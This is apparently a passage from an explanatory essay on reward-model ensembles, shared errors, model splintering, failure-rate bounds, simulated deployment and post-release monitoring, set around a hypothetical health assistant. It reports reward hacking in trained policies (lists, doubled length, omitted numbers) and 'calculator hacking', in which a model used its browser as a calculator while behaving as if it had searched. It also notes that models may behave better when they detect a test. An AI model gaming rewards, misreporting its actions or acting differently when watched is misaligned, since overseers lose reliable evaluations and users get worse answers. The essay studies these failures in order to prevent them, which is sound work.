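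Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and 25 per cent of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. Their ensembles had five members. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score never declined under the two cautious rules, but it did decline under averaging the members' scores when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over single models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

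Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in later training. In best-of-64 selection, summaries chosen by the first kind beat the reference policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the second and 85.3 per cent for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of these models' errors. With a different language model as the judge, the researchers found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

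They also found faults that no ensemble prevented. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, the policies wrote short summaries that left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

### Why every member can miss the same factor

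Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why agreement provides so little reassurance. Suppose each of J models gives a score equal to the true quality plus a shared error c plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error doesn't appear in the second line. If all five of the company's reward models give no credit for a needed drug warning, they agree perfectly, and a variance penalty subtracts nothing. Adding a sixth model reduces only the independent part of the error.

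No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that every model in the ensemble shares. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error, so adding any quantity to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. Each model could therefore give the same scores whether warnings are worth 2.4 points or nothing, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

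If the errors of any two models in an ensemble have correlation ρ, J models are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand models would be worth fewer than two. But they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's noise looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the four models may be worth more than 1.5 independent ones.

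Ensemble members can share errors because they share training data. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on identical preference pairs, starting from the same pretrained model, and varied only the random seeds. If a factor never varied within those pairs, the members' scores for it depend mostly on their shared base model, so they will probably agree. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples, but too little of it far from the training data. A policy can move into that distant region, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

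The company would therefore gain more from three reward models with different base models and different groups of labellers than from ten copies with different seeds. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models that ranked freedom and love differently would at least have disagreed. Such an ensemble costs more, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objected to the memory and computing power that even ordinary ensembles need.

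Several methods from 2026 estimate uncertainty in other ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar responses before best-of-n selection. This penalty can work even when every reward model would agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to output a calibrated range and gives unreliable scores less influence on the policy. The paper reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between models with disagreement between annotators, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents in decision-making and control simulations.

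A penalty for unfamiliarity is the most relevant of these to an unknown factor, because it doesn't require anyone's scores to differ. But a fluent answer about a supplement that leaves out a drug warning looks like thousands of answers in the training data, so no penalty would apply. An unusually careful answer might also look less familiar and lose points.

### When a concept comes apart

People define goals using an imperfect model of the world. When they or the AI system adopt a different model, a concept in the goal may divide into several, and the goal no longer determines what to do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. For example, physicists who replace the ideal gas law with more detailed equations find that "a litre of gas" now covers cases that behave differently. A reward defined in terms of honour would have a similar problem in a society that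 now distinguishes several ideas the word once covered.

In the health company's general chat data, "the user" is nearly always both the person typing and the person the advice is about. Suppose a woman who wants a quick answer asks about a supplement for her elderly father, who takes six medicines. The preference pairs contain nothing about whose interests should come first, because the question almost never arose.

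Armstrong proposes concentrating on the transition from one imperfect model to the next, without trying to approximate a perfect set of values. The system should detect when a concept is splitting, then extend it sensibly to the new cases, act conservatively, or ask a person. He later named the extension step concept extrapolation. Asking works when people have a clear preference that they never spelled out. If they have no settled view, more labels will only record their confusion, and somebody has to decide. The company could then adopt a rule that the patient's safety outranks the questioner's convenience.

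He also criticizes methods like inverse reward design that start from a full space of possible rewards. The hard part is finding the missing feature, and once somebody has supplied it, one can always describe the update as a probability calculation.

In reply, one critic argued that splintering and unfamiliar data are different problems. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs fails when shown a white cat because its surroundings have changed, while its categories have stayed the same. Preventing that failure requires monitoring the surroundings, but preventing trouble from a system that revises its own concepts requires changing how it learns. Armstrong questioned whether the distinction matters, and the critic agreed that the remedies may be much the same once either problem has occurred. A reward model that stays fixed after training is like the classifier, so the critic's distinction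 suggests that the company should mainly watch for new kinds of questions and for people whose standards have changed.

The critic also doubted that detection could be complete. Measures of uncertainty prevent many failures, but nobody should expect them to catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree. That seems right, but then a system that asks for help when it detects splintering will sometimes fail to ask. Another suggestion was to define the reward only by sensor readings and commands, which keep their meaning when the system's model changes. This approach suits a thermostat better than a health assistant, whose purpose depends on concepts such as safety and evidence.

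### What zero failures can establish

Suppose that before the company decides whether to release the assistant, clinicians check 1,000 answers and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At a million answers a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 serious failures a day. To lower that limit to 10 a day, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 answers and find no serious failures.

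The calculation requires independent cases from the setting where the system will be used. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions provide much less information than a thousand separate questions. The limit also applies only to the overall failure rate. If 2 per cent of users ask about a supplement while taking an interacting medicine, a sample of a thousand contains about 20 of their questions, and zero failures among 20 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent for that group.

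The checkers also have to recognise a failure when they read one. If they notice half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.6 per cent. If they don't know that a factor matters, they notice none of the failures it causes, and the calculation gives no limit for that factor.

For failures that people can recognise, sampling many answers to each test question can reveal risks that a single answer misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given question produces a bad answer and convert it to −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, this value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions asked, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest and extend it. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The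 method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites newer work on rare failures, including methods that use a model's internal activity.

Earlier use is the best source of realistic questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tried on four releases in its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies. After release, the same graders repeated the count on real conversations, so the researchers could check how well the first count had predicted the second.

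For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. In the worst case, it predicted that a fault would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the fault occurred 35.2 times. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments.

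In that fault, which the researchers call calculator hacking, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The fault was once unknown, but an automated search of simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out. The researchers established this only afterwards, and for one fairly common fault. They acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. Old conversations also can't reveal problems that arise only when the product gains a new ability, such as ordering supplements.

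Realistic questions also matter because an assistant may behave better when it detects a test, in which case the company would learn little from zero failures on an obvious one. A GPT-5.2 detector identified at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests as tests, but flagged only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The health company has no earlier medical product, so it would have to start with general chat logs or a public collection. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

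### What to watch after release

A small release can supply the missing conversations, and it limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Suppose an unknown fault affects one answer in 1,000, and clinicians read 200 randomly chosen answers a week. They have an 18 per cent chance of encountering the fault in the first week and an 86 per cent chance within ten weeks. In those ten weeks, users would receive about 70,000 faulty answers if the company served a million answers a day, but only about 700 if it served 10,000 a day. The clinicians' chance of encountering the fault is the same in both cases because they read the same number of answers.

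The company can also restrict what it releases. The assistant could answer general questions about supplements but send anyone who mentions a prescription medicine to a pharmacist, until the company has enough evidence about how the assistant answers such users. The assistant should not be able to place orders during this period, since a user can ignore a bad answer more easily than return a bad purchase.

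| What to watch | What it can reveal | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' comments on randomly chosen answers, in their own words | Factors missing from the company's list | New labels when the same unlisted fault appears in unrelated answers |
| Weekly counts of known faults, using the same graders as before release | A change in something the company already tracks | An investigation above a preset count, and withdrawal if the fault could injure someone |
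| Disagreement between varied reward models, and the detector for unfamiliar inputs | New kinds of questions or answers | Clinicians label the most extreme cases and some ordinary ones |
| Complaints, and reports from pharmacists and doctors | Faults that somebody noticed outside the conversation | A same-day review of any report of injury |
| Health outcomes among volunteers | Harm that doesn't show in the text | Withdrawal of the affected function after a confirmed serious case |
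| New topics, languages, groups of users and abilities | Use that the tests did not cover | New tests before the company allows that use to grow |

The clinicians' free-text comments are the most useful way to find an unknown factor, because the company doesn't have to name the factor first. A form with boxes for accuracy, tone and safety would lose much of this advantage. The comments won't help if the clinicians miss the factor too, so the company also needs reports from pharmacists and patients.

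The company should choose the thresholds before release, when nobody is yet defending a popular product. If it forecasts 5 missed warnings in each weekly sample of 1,000 relevant answers, chance alone would produce 12 or more about once in 180 weeks, so 12 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A single confirmed injury should count for more than any weekly total. The person who can order a withdrawal should not need the product team's agreement.

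Withdrawing a model also requires an earlier version to restore. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within days because it still had one. But if the health company's earlier version was trained with the same reward model, that version may have the same flaw. The company should keep a version from before any training with that reward model, and be able to switch off one kind of answer without shutting down the whole service.

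The company should collect new labels on the assistant's current answers, and count how often the factor appears in the new pairs before it retrains. Liu and colleagues list maintenance after deployment among the practical costs of reward models, and clinicians' time would probably be the largest part of that cost here. The company should keep some of the clinicians' judgements out of training as an independent test, even if it wants to save money by training on every comment they write.
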